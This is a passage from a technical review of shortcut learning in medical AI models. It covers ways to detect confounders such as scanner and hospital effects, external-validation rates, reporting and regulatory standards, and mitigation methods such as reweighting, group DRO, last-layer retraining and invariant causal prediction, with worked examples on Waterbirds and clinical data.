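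In *Detection of Confounders and Potential Confounders in Computed Tomography Lung Datasets*, Fetisov, Goldgof and colleagues (2025) present a method that searches CT metadata for influential factors with little human input. In two data sets, controlling for those factors raised classification accuracy by 5 to 15%. This is good evidence that the factors matter, but less clear evidence that they are shortcuts. A shortcut normally raises accuracy on cases from the same source, so removing it should lower accuracy there. The factors may have acted mainly as noise that made the real signal harder to learn.

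Metadata can also omit the relevant difference. Soliman found that scans of a test object had the same kernel label, "STANDARD", even though the images were built by two different methods. Four simple measurements of noise and sharpness could distinguish those images with an AUC of 0.995. On real scans, they could identify the kernel with an AUC of about 0.95. A data set may therefore pass the metadata test and still contain a shortcut in the pixels.

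To check whether a trained network's internal features reveal which hospital an image came from, developers can freeze the network and train a small classifier to predict the hospital from those features. A high AUC means that the network could use the hospital to make its predictions, but doesn't show that it does. For example, a classifier trained on the features of Soliman's detector from three manufacturers' scanners could identify the kernel on a fourth manufacturer's scans with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98, yet the detector was about equally confident with either kernel. A low AUC doesn't rule out that the features reveal the hospital, because a more complex classifier might find what a simple one missed.

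### Heat maps

A heat map needs no outside data and can point to a shortcut nobody suspected, such as the metal letters that Zech and colleagues' maps highlighted.

The maps show where a network found its information but not what the information was. If a network recognises a scanner by the texture of its images, the map may highlight the lungs, where a doctor would want the network to look. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can exploit cues that people cannot easily see. Even an accurate map would not help a person recognise such a cue.

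Some saliency maps are also inaccurate. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, which wipes out what a network has learned. Several popular methods still produced very similar maps, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to use known spurious signals. Explanation methods often failed to reveal these signals to someone who didn't know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur.

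*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* compares the heat maps of three models to test for a shortcut and find where in the image it lies. This method relies less on human judgment than inspecting maps one at a time, but it still requires the maps to be accurate. A heat map is probably most useful for suggesting an edit to try.

### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a network encodes an attribute to see whether its errors changed. In their main experiment, each network turned a chest X-ray into features and used them to predict both a disease and the patient's age. A setting controlled how the age output affected these features during training. Positive values made the features carry more information about age, and negative values made them carry less. The researchers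 trained 125 networks, with five random starts for each of 25 values of the setting.

For each network, the researchers trained a simple predictor to read age from the features. Its average error measured the encoding. A network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, and guessing the average age every time gave 13.6 years. They also measured unfairness as s, the average size of two slopes: how steeply the detection rate and the false-alarm rate changed with age. Over an age difference of Δa years, performance changes by a factor of about

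e^(s × Δa)

so s = 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between age error and unfairness across the networks, leaving out those with an AUC below 0.8. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer.

The disease in the table is effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The researchers made the second and third data sets by dropping selected patients from the first.

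| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Link with age strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Ages balanced | approximately none | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The method responded as it should when the researchers strengthened or removed the link. The experiment also shows that reading an attribute from the features is not enough to detect a shortcut. Among networks whose features predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by 47% per decade after training on the strengthened link, but by 1.6% after training on balanced data.

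Brown and colleagues also tested a skin model that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Patients with and without acne differed in mean age by 18.6 years, and the model encoded age strongly, but the correlation was −0.18 with a p-value of 0.07. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. This is hard to reconcile with the original X-ray data, where they count a correlation of −0.22 as a shortcut. The two correlations are similar, but only the X-ray result has a p-value below the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. Training more networks could make a weak correlation significant, and they acknowledge that the method does not measure how strong a shortcut is.

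Their definition of a shortcut also differs from the one used here. They count any use of an attribute as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, even if the attribute influences the disease, as age often does. Their test for age would not detect reliance on a scanner mark that caused equal errors at every age. The method also requires patients' demographic data and retraining the network many times, so a hospital cannot use the method on a finished product it has bought.

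### Estimating outside performance from one data set

Ong Ly and colleagues estimate how well a model will do elsewhere without any outside data. They shuffle the pixels of every image, so that no doctor could read it, and train a new model on the result. Shuffling destroys shapes but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. They do the same to the time points of heart recordings and the words and letters of discharge summaries. If the new model still does better than chance, they attribute the excess to shortcuts and subtract it:

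estimated outside AUC = AUC on ordinary data − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5

For CT scans of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs, the formula gives 0.95 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.60. The AUC on scans from a separate hospital department was 0.66. The table shows seven of their eleven comparisons. MIMIC and CheXpert are large collections of chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford. Rounding makes some estimates differ from the formula by 0.01.

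| Data | Ordinary AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
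| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the ordinary AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Some of the estimate's errors were in opposite directions and cancelled in that average; its average absolute error was about 0.05. In the two comparisons that started from CheXpert alone, the ordinary AUC was closer to the truth than the estimate was.

The formula assumes that nothing a model can learn from shuffled data will work elsewhere. This is roughly right on average, since models trained on shuffled data scored only 0.52 on shuffled outside data. For electrocardiograms they scored 0.60, and the estimate was off by 0.18. One of the two conditions in that test was thickened heart muscle, which can produce larger voltages that shuffling does not remove. Ong Ly and colleagues give the similar example of obesity, which is a risk factor for an enlarged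 heart and may also change the brightness of an X-ray.

Subtraction can also make the estimate too low, because it treats the ordinary model as fully dependent on the shortcut, though that model may have learned the shape of the heartbeat as well. The estimate can also be higher than the outside AUC, as it was for the COVID-19 X-rays, because shuffling misses any shortcut that depends on shape or position without changing the mix of values.

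### How often researchers test models elsewhere

Most published medical models have no external test. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of studies mostly from before 2020, found external tests in 31% of them. More recent reviews of other fields found similar or lower shares. The share was about a third in the review of kidney-injury models and 31% (9 of 29 studies) in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*. It was 21.6% in *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models*, and none of the externally tested models used machine learning. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* found independent tests for 3 of 44 models (7%).

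Some external tests are also weak. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, which covers pregnancies with gestational diabetes, found that 12 of 103 models had been externally validated. Nine of the 12 were tested on later patients from the same centre, and none was tested by independent researchers.

The radiology review could compare internal and external scores in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. In the kidney-injury review, the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. These figures may understate the drop if researchers are less likely to run or publish tests they expect to go badly. They also combine the effects of shortcuts, case mix and other differences between hospitals.

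### Reporting standards and regulation

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a paper on a medical prediction model should report. The paper should give the number and location of the centres, and any differences between the training and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. It should also report performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals, and, "if examined", how performance varies between hospitals. The statement does not prescribe how to test a model, so a paper based on one random split of the data could follow every item.

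*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models, with 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, which applied it, the tool covers whether the data are representative, whether the predictors will be available when doctors need the prediction, and how the researchers validated the model. The question about availability could expose shortcuts in health records. For example, it might have led a reader to object to the first Epic sepsis model's use of antibiotic orders.

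Soliman reports that two American radiology bodies approved a practice parameter in May 2026. It recommends that hospitals test an imaging model locally before using it, then monitor it with rules for when to stop. Facilities that adopt these practices can earn a voluntary designation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with its Canadian and British counterparts, has published non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. According to Ong Ly and colleagues' summary, the fourth principle is that training and test sets should not overlap and that developers should consider how and where the data were acquired. If developers avoid overlap in hospitals as well as patients, they cannot rely on a random split.

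The public record suggests that practice falls well short of them. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices. About half had a reported clinical performance study at the time of approval, and for a quarter the documents stated that nobody had done one. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave results by sex. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found study locations for only 127 of 691 devices (18%). Nearly all of these devices (97%) came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Studies published elsewhere supply only some of the missing information. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review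 of radiology products, found that 77 of 545 validation studies gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the product's performance in it.

The EU AI Act will impose duties on developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to account for the geographical and functional setting where people will use the system. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health or safety. A developer could hardly meet these duties with COVID-19 images from one source and healthy images from another, but the article does not specifically require a test at an outside hospital. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

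## Removing shortcuts through the data or the training rule

Once developers find a shortcut, they can change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the outcome, or change the training rule so that using the shortcut helps a model less. Researchers have compared many of these methods on Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird pictures.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the set by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 95% show a bird on the matching background:

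| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 pictures in the validation set, which is used to choose settings such as the learning rate, and 5,794 in the test set. In both sets, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water.

A model that used only the background would still have an average accuracy of 95%, because researchers weight each group in that average by its share of the training set. Average accuracy therefore usually falls a little when a network stops using the background.

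### Balancing and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to discard pictures until all four groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing data by discarding or reweighting it did as well as the more complicated methods of the time.

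Discarding data, even 95% of it, can help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help the classifier that leaves the widest gap between two classes, when the data include occasional extreme cases. Roughly, a large group contains more extreme cases than a small one, and they push the boundary towards the small group. Groups of equal size push the boundary about equally hard.

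Reweighting keeps every picture but makes some count for more. Let y be the type of bird and z the background. Each picture gets the weight

w(y, z) = P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

Multiplying a group's share of the data, P(y, z), by this weight gives P(y) × P(z), the share the group would have if bird and background were independent. The overall shares of waterbirds and water backgrounds stay the same.

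| Group | Pictures | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

Before weighting, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds have a land background. After weighting, 74% of each do, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

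Weighting makes estimates less precise. The 56 photographs that now supply 74% of the weight for waterbirds each count nearly 15 times as much as they would without weighting, and so does any peculiarity in them. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is about 1,190, a quarter of the actual number of photographs, which means the weighted data estimate an average about as precisely as 1,190 equally weighted photographs would.

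Reweighting also needs a record of the background in every training picture and some pictures from every group, because weights cannot replace a missing group. The 56 waterbirds on land must resemble those the model will later classify. The weights must also suit the new population. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, recommends weighting and matching when developers know the joint distribution of the confounder and the outcome in that population. If waterbirds there do stay mostly on water, training on the weighted data loses useful information.

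### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Fixed weights reflect how rare a group is, which may differ from how hard it is to learn. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair data set in which words such as "never" suggest a contradiction, Sagawa and colleagues found that giving every group equal weight lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%. Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), adjusts the weights during training. Instead of the average loss over all cases, it minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

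min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The sum runs over the n_g training cases in group g. The algorithm starts with a weight q_g for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training case from a randomly chosen group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × ℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this case, by an amount proportional to q_g.

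Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.1, after ten updates for each group at those losses, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Training then focuses mainly on the group with the higher loss until that loss falls.

Group DRO fails if the network can fit all its training data. With the usual settings, networks classified practically every training picture correctly, so no group had a noticeable loss for the algorithm to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% under both ERM and group DRO.

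Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. On Waterbirds, they raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value. Under ERM, the network then fit the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 84.6% under group DRO. Stopping after a single pass through the data had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracy of 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for group DRO.

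The smallest group's accuracy still dropped by 15.4 points from training pictures to new ones, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To allow for larger drops in smaller groups, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. The added term is nearly eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

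### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, which may mean paying people to note the background in thousands of pictures. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Just Train Twice* by using a network's mistakes. They train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time and collect the training cases it gets wrong. They then train a second network with each of those cases repeated many times.

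The method relies on the first network learning the shortcut before it memorises the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% under ERM to 86.7%, and average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

By the paper's figures, more than half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, which are not exceptions because the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network missed these because waterbirds are uncommon in the training set. Repeating them still helped, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when the researchers left them out. Swapping each mistake for a random picture from the same group made almost no difference (86%). Just Train Twice therefore seems to work by roughly reweighting groups,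 and the particular pictures hardly matter.

The method still needs group labels for validation. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is worse than ERM. Labels for a tenth of the validation set, about 120 images, were enough to reach 86.9%, but a twentieth gave only 76.0%.

### Retraining only the last layer

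A network that relies on the background may still have learned what birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a network trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds test pictures was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

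An image network turns a picture into a long list of features, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. If the features describe both the bird and the background, only the last layer's weights need to change. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network normally, discard the last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set of validation pictures with equal numbers from each group. They use a penalty that pushes most of the new layer's weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the results, and the whole second stage takes minutes.

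The table compares the methods by average accuracy (before the slash) and worst-group accuracy (after it). The reweighting figures come from Sagawa and colleagues. The rest come from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, which gives no averages for discarding data.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 98.1 / 74.9 | 95.3 / 46.9 | 82.8 / 65.9 |
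| Discarding data | Training and validation | – / 89.1 | – / 85.6 | – / 68.9 |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 95.1 / 88.0 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 81.2 / 64.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 78.6 / 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 94.2 / 92.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 82.1 / 74.7 |

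Every method beats ERM on worst-group accuracy, except reweighting on MultiNLI. The ranking of the best methods is less certain, because ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 63.7%, 72.6% or 74.9% in the three main papers. Differences in tuning can therefore matter more than the few points between group DRO and last-layer retraining.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the rest of the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle experiment and could recover the vehicle almost perfectly as long as the digit didn't match the label in at least 1% of training pictures. When the digit always matched, the vehicle was much harder to recover. They also tried to make a standard image network classify by shape instead of texture. In pictures where the two conflict, the network originally followed shape 21.4% of the time.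 Retraining the last layer on pictures without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gives 81.4%.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to features selected from all the layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

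### Later comparisons

*ProME* (2026) presents a method that uses group labels only for validation, as last-layer retraining does. Among methods with the same access to labels, it ranks first on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 93.1%, and second on CelebA, with 89.3%. These are only 0.2 and 1.0 points above the 2022 figures for last-layer retraining. Accuracy on Waterbirds is evidently close to its maximum, so the benchmark can hardly separate the best methods.

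CivilComments leaves more room for improvement. The task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is a mention of an identity such as a religion or a race. *ProME* reports 78.7% accuracy in the worst group, against 72.2% for the next best method and 70.1% for last-layer retraining in 2022. The ranking combines published results from different protocols, so it has the same weakness as the table above.

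### Masking and editing images

If developers know where a shortcut is in an image, they can cover it. In the background experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, the network trained on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on grey test pictures but only 75.2% on ordinary ones, about the same as ERM. It had not learned to ignore real backgrounds because it had seen only grey ones in training. Developers who mask the training images therefore usually need to mask new images in the same way, and in medicine that requires reliable software for finding the lungs or the lesion.

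Another option is to leave the image whole and penalise the network during training if its output is sensitive to a region that someone has marked as irrelevant. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares several such penalties on six data sets, including photographs of skin lesions. Methods that limit how much any change in the marked region can alter the output performed best, and the paper's own version was usually the best.

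Another method leaves the network unchanged and damps its internal features when it is used. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* tests this with maps of the regions associated with a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy improved by about 54% for ResNet50, a standard network. The researchers needed labelled groups to choose the damping strength, so this method also depends on labels.

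Masks cannot remove a scanner's texture because it runs through the whole image. *Augmentation*, adding altered copies of the training images, can deal with some shortcuts of this kind. A developer could paste every waterbird onto many backgrounds, or give X-rays from each hospital the brightness and sharpness of the others. This creates new exceptions, whereas reweighting repeats the 56 old ones.

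Developers can use image generators to make synthetic counterfactual images, which show how the same patient's X-ray might have looked with one thing changed, such as without a chest drain or on another hospital's scanner. They give both versions the same diagnosis and train the network to predict the same risk for each. This is sound only if the edit leaves the signs of disease unchanged. A generator trained on few images of collapsed lungs without drains may well make the lung look inflated when it removes the drain. Because the edited image would still be labeled as a collapsed lung, the network would then learn to ignore the collapse.

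### Removing hospital information

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to identify the hospital from the main network's features. The main network learns to predict the disease while making the adversary fail, usually by minimising

disease loss − λ × adversary's loss

A larger λ penalizes the main network more heavily for features that reveal the hospital. The pneumonia network trained not to use the direction of the X-ray beam is an example of this approach.

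If hospitals have different disease rates, training a model to hide which hospital a patient came from can also remove information about the disease. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients at hospital A have pneumonia, but only 50 of 1,000 at hospital B. A perfect model would flag 40% of patients at A and 5% at B, so its output would help the adversary predict the hospital. The requirement to hide the hospital therefore rules out the perfect model, even though that model uses no shortcut. To reveal nothing about the hospital, a model has to flag the same share of patients at both. If it flags 20%, or 200 patients at each hospital, it misses at least 200 cases at A and raises at least 150 false alarms at B. Any share between 5% and 40% leads to at least 350 errors in total among the 2,000 patients.

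A better requirement is that the features should not reveal the hospital among patients with the disease, or among patients without it. The perfect model meets this requirement. But the requirement can still remove useful information. If hospital A's pneumonia patients are more seriously ill, the features can't reveal severity either. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* argues more generally that forcing features to be independent of a shortcut discards any medical information correlated with it.

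Chaibub Neto uses linear models to remove a known confounder more selectively. His method estimates how much of each feature is due to the confounder and how much to the outcome, then subtracts only the confounder's part. Suppose a measure of cloudiness averages 20 in patients with pneumonia and 10 in other patients, whatever the hospital. With the disease rates above, the average is 14 at A and 10.5 at B. A regression on the hospital alone would assign the difference of 3.5 to the hospital, and subtracting it would remove real signal. A regression on both hospital and disease would estimate the hospital's effect as zero.

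He also shows that developers must adjust new patients' features as well as the training data. If scanner A adds 3.5 to every reading, a model trained on corrected readings will misjudge uncorrected ones. To make the adjustment, developers need to know each new patient's hospital but not the diagnosis. The method depends on the linear model being correct and on nobody having overlooked another confounder. Other methods look for relations that stay the same across several populations, instead of removing a known confounder.

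### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Almost every method so far requires someone to suspect the shortcut. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does, because a developer has to know about a spurious correlation to label the validation groups. Zech and colleagues would have had trouble suspecting their shortcut in advance, since they learned only after their experiment that two departments used different scanners.

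Group DRO can help even when its groups are based on a rough guess at the shortcut. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by whether the person was wearing lipstick instead of by gender, the actual shortcut. They added four distracting attributes, such as glasses and a double chin, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick is an unusually good stand-in for gender, and a developer who did not suspect that gender mattered might not have chosen it.

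Srivastava and colleagues show ordinary people a training case with its label and ask them to guess other reasons why those features might go with that outcome. For example, an underweight patient with heart disease may smoke. They then train the model to withstand changes in how common these reasons are. The model doesn't need annotations for new cases. Accuracy rose by 5% to 10% in recognising rotated digits, and by 1.5% to 5% in analysing police stops in New York, where location was the confounder. Annotators can use common sense to suggest smoking or location, but they are unlikely to think of the compression software in a hospital's image archive.

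### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Suppose the Waterbirds pictures also had a photographer's watermark that usually matched the type of bird. A network scores each picture, and a positive score means the right answer. The bird's shape always adds 1. The background adds 1.5 if it matches the bird and subtracts 1.5 if it doesn't, and the watermark adds or subtracts 1 in the same way. A developer then randomises the backgrounds and retrains the network. Shape now adds 1.5, the watermark adds or subtracts 1.8, and the background has no effect.

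| Misleading features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Background | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Watermark | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The worst score has improved, but the network now makes mistakes on pictures where only the watermark is misleading, which it used to get right. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Something similar happened in the knee X-ray study, where the networks began relying on cues they had not used before.

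*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses the effect for methods in which software proposes edits, such as a new background, and a validator decides which ones preserve the label. In a simplified linear model, Alavi proves that removing more of the shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups. Deep networks behaved the same way in his experiments. This partly answers the objection, since it suggests that developers should keep removing shortcuts after the first, but it is less reassuring for a hospital whose patients are in a group that loses accuracy.

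The validator must also be reliable. If it accepts too many edits that alter the bird, the network learns to ignore the bird. On Waterbirds and on a set of car pictures with several shortcuts, Alavi's method outperformed methods that use group labels when it was given a library known to contain the right edits. That advantage depends on the library, which developers of a new medical system would not have.

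### From birds to patients

Success on Waterbirds may not carry over to clinical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck on the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto pictures of malignant lesions to fill this missing group in the validation and test sets.

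| Group | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After retraining, the network detected many more cancers, but it also misclassified many more benign lesions without a patch as malignant. The patch may have had little to do with either change. Under ERM, the network missed about as many malignant lesions with a patch as without one, so patches did not cause the misses. Only 12% of the training images showed malignant lesions, compared with half of the retraining images, which would make the new last layer more likely to predict "malignant". Lowering the threshold for that prediction might have had much the same effect.

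The 98.6% in the last row is also suspicious. All the patches on malignant lesions were pasted and all those on benign lesions were real, so the retrained layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Le and colleagues found some individual features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can only change the weight of such a mixed feature.

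*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* compares mitigation methods on the chest-drain shortcut. The researchers selected X-rays so that 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of patients without one had no drain. In the table, the AUC before the slash is for patients who fit this pattern, and the AUC after it is for patients who don't. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are medical foundation models. The researchers added a small classifier on top of each but did not otherwise change them.

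| Method | DenseNet-121 | MedSigLIP | MedImageInsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | >0.99 / 0.23 | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.64 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.81 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.69 |
| ERM, recalibrated | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.89 |

The AUC of 0.23 means the DenseNet usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. Last-layer retraining helped with these exceptions but left the DenseNet below chance, much worse than on Waterbirds. An adversarial method did best among the established methods that change how the DenseNet is trained, but clearly worse than the paper's own penalty. That penalty only equalises average scores between patients with and without drains, separately for the sick and the healthy.

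The most successful correction for the DenseNet was recalibration, which converts each group's scores to what they would be if the disease were equally common in both. For example, if 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, a score of 0.75 in the first group and 0.25 in the second both become 0.5. Recalibration raised the AUC for exceptions from 0.23 to 0.73 without retraining, so the DenseNet must have already learned some real signs of a collapsed lung.

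The test set had only 100 images, and another network had supplied the drain labels for the training images, so small differences between methods mean little. Recalibration seems to have overcorrected in both foundation models, because the exceptions ended up with a higher AUC than the typical patients. Recalibration also requires a record of whether each new patient has a drain. In a hospital where most patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, the equalised scores would underestimate those patients' risk.

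## Learning from several populations at once

Most of the methods in the previous section require someone to name the shortcut first. Data from several populations can sometimes expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, because a shortcut's link with the outcome often differs from one population to another. Developers have a reason to distrust an association that varies among their populations, whereas one that is the same in all of them may also hold in a new population.

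Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of cow pictures from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Grass is a good sign of a cow in both countries, but how good varies, whereas cows have the same shape everywhere. Developers usually pool and shuffle such pictures before training. This discards the record of where each picture came from, which is the only evidence in the data that grass is less reliable than shape.

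An association can also hold in every population at hand and fail later, as the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs might.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. Under the conditions described earlier, an outcome keeps the same relation to the full set of its direct causes, so that set must be among those whose relation to the outcome is stable. The procedure has three steps:

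1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome has the same relation to those features in every population, and reject the set if the differences are too large to be due to chance.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every remaining set.

Two hypothetical towns have 10,000 people each. In both, 14% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer. In town A, 30% of people smoke, and 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have stained teeth. In town B, 20% of people smoke, and fluoride has stained the teeth of 70% of smokers and 70% of non-smokers.

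| Features in the set | Cancer risk, town A | Cancer risk, town B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.6% | No |
| Teeth | 10.4% stained, 3.1% unstained | 3.6% for both | No |
| Smoking | 14% smokers, 1% non-smokers | 14% smokers, 1% non-smokers | Yes |
| Smoking and teeth | 14% smokers, 1% non-smokers, whatever their teeth | The same | Yes |

The last two sets remain. Smoking is the only feature in both, so the procedure returns smoking.

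The quicker of the paper's two tests fits one model to the pooled data and compares its errors across populations. When fitted to both towns together, a model that uses only tooth staining predicts a cancer risk of 5.4% for people with stained teeth and 3.2% for people without. It therefore predicts 377 cancers in town A, where 490 occur, and 473 in town B, where 360 occur.

With the usual 5% threshold, the chance that the final list includes anything other than a direct cause is at most 5%. This is because the test rejects the true set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, and when it doesn't reject that set, the list can contain only features from it, whatever happens to the other sets. Weak data make the list shorter, but the 5% limit still holds. If each town had only 200 people, chance would often hide the difference in the second row of the table. The set with only teeth and the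 set with only smoking might then both remain, and since they have no feature in common, the list would be empty.

The procedure may fail to name any causes even with unlimited data. If 30% of people smoked in town B too, the cancer rate would be 4.9% in both towns, so the empty set would remain and the procedure would name no causes. It also names none when there is only one population, because there is nothing to compare. Developers can split a single data set, for example by age, but Peters and colleagues require that the outcome not affect the variable used for the split. Splitting patients by whether they cough could create the selection problem described earlier.

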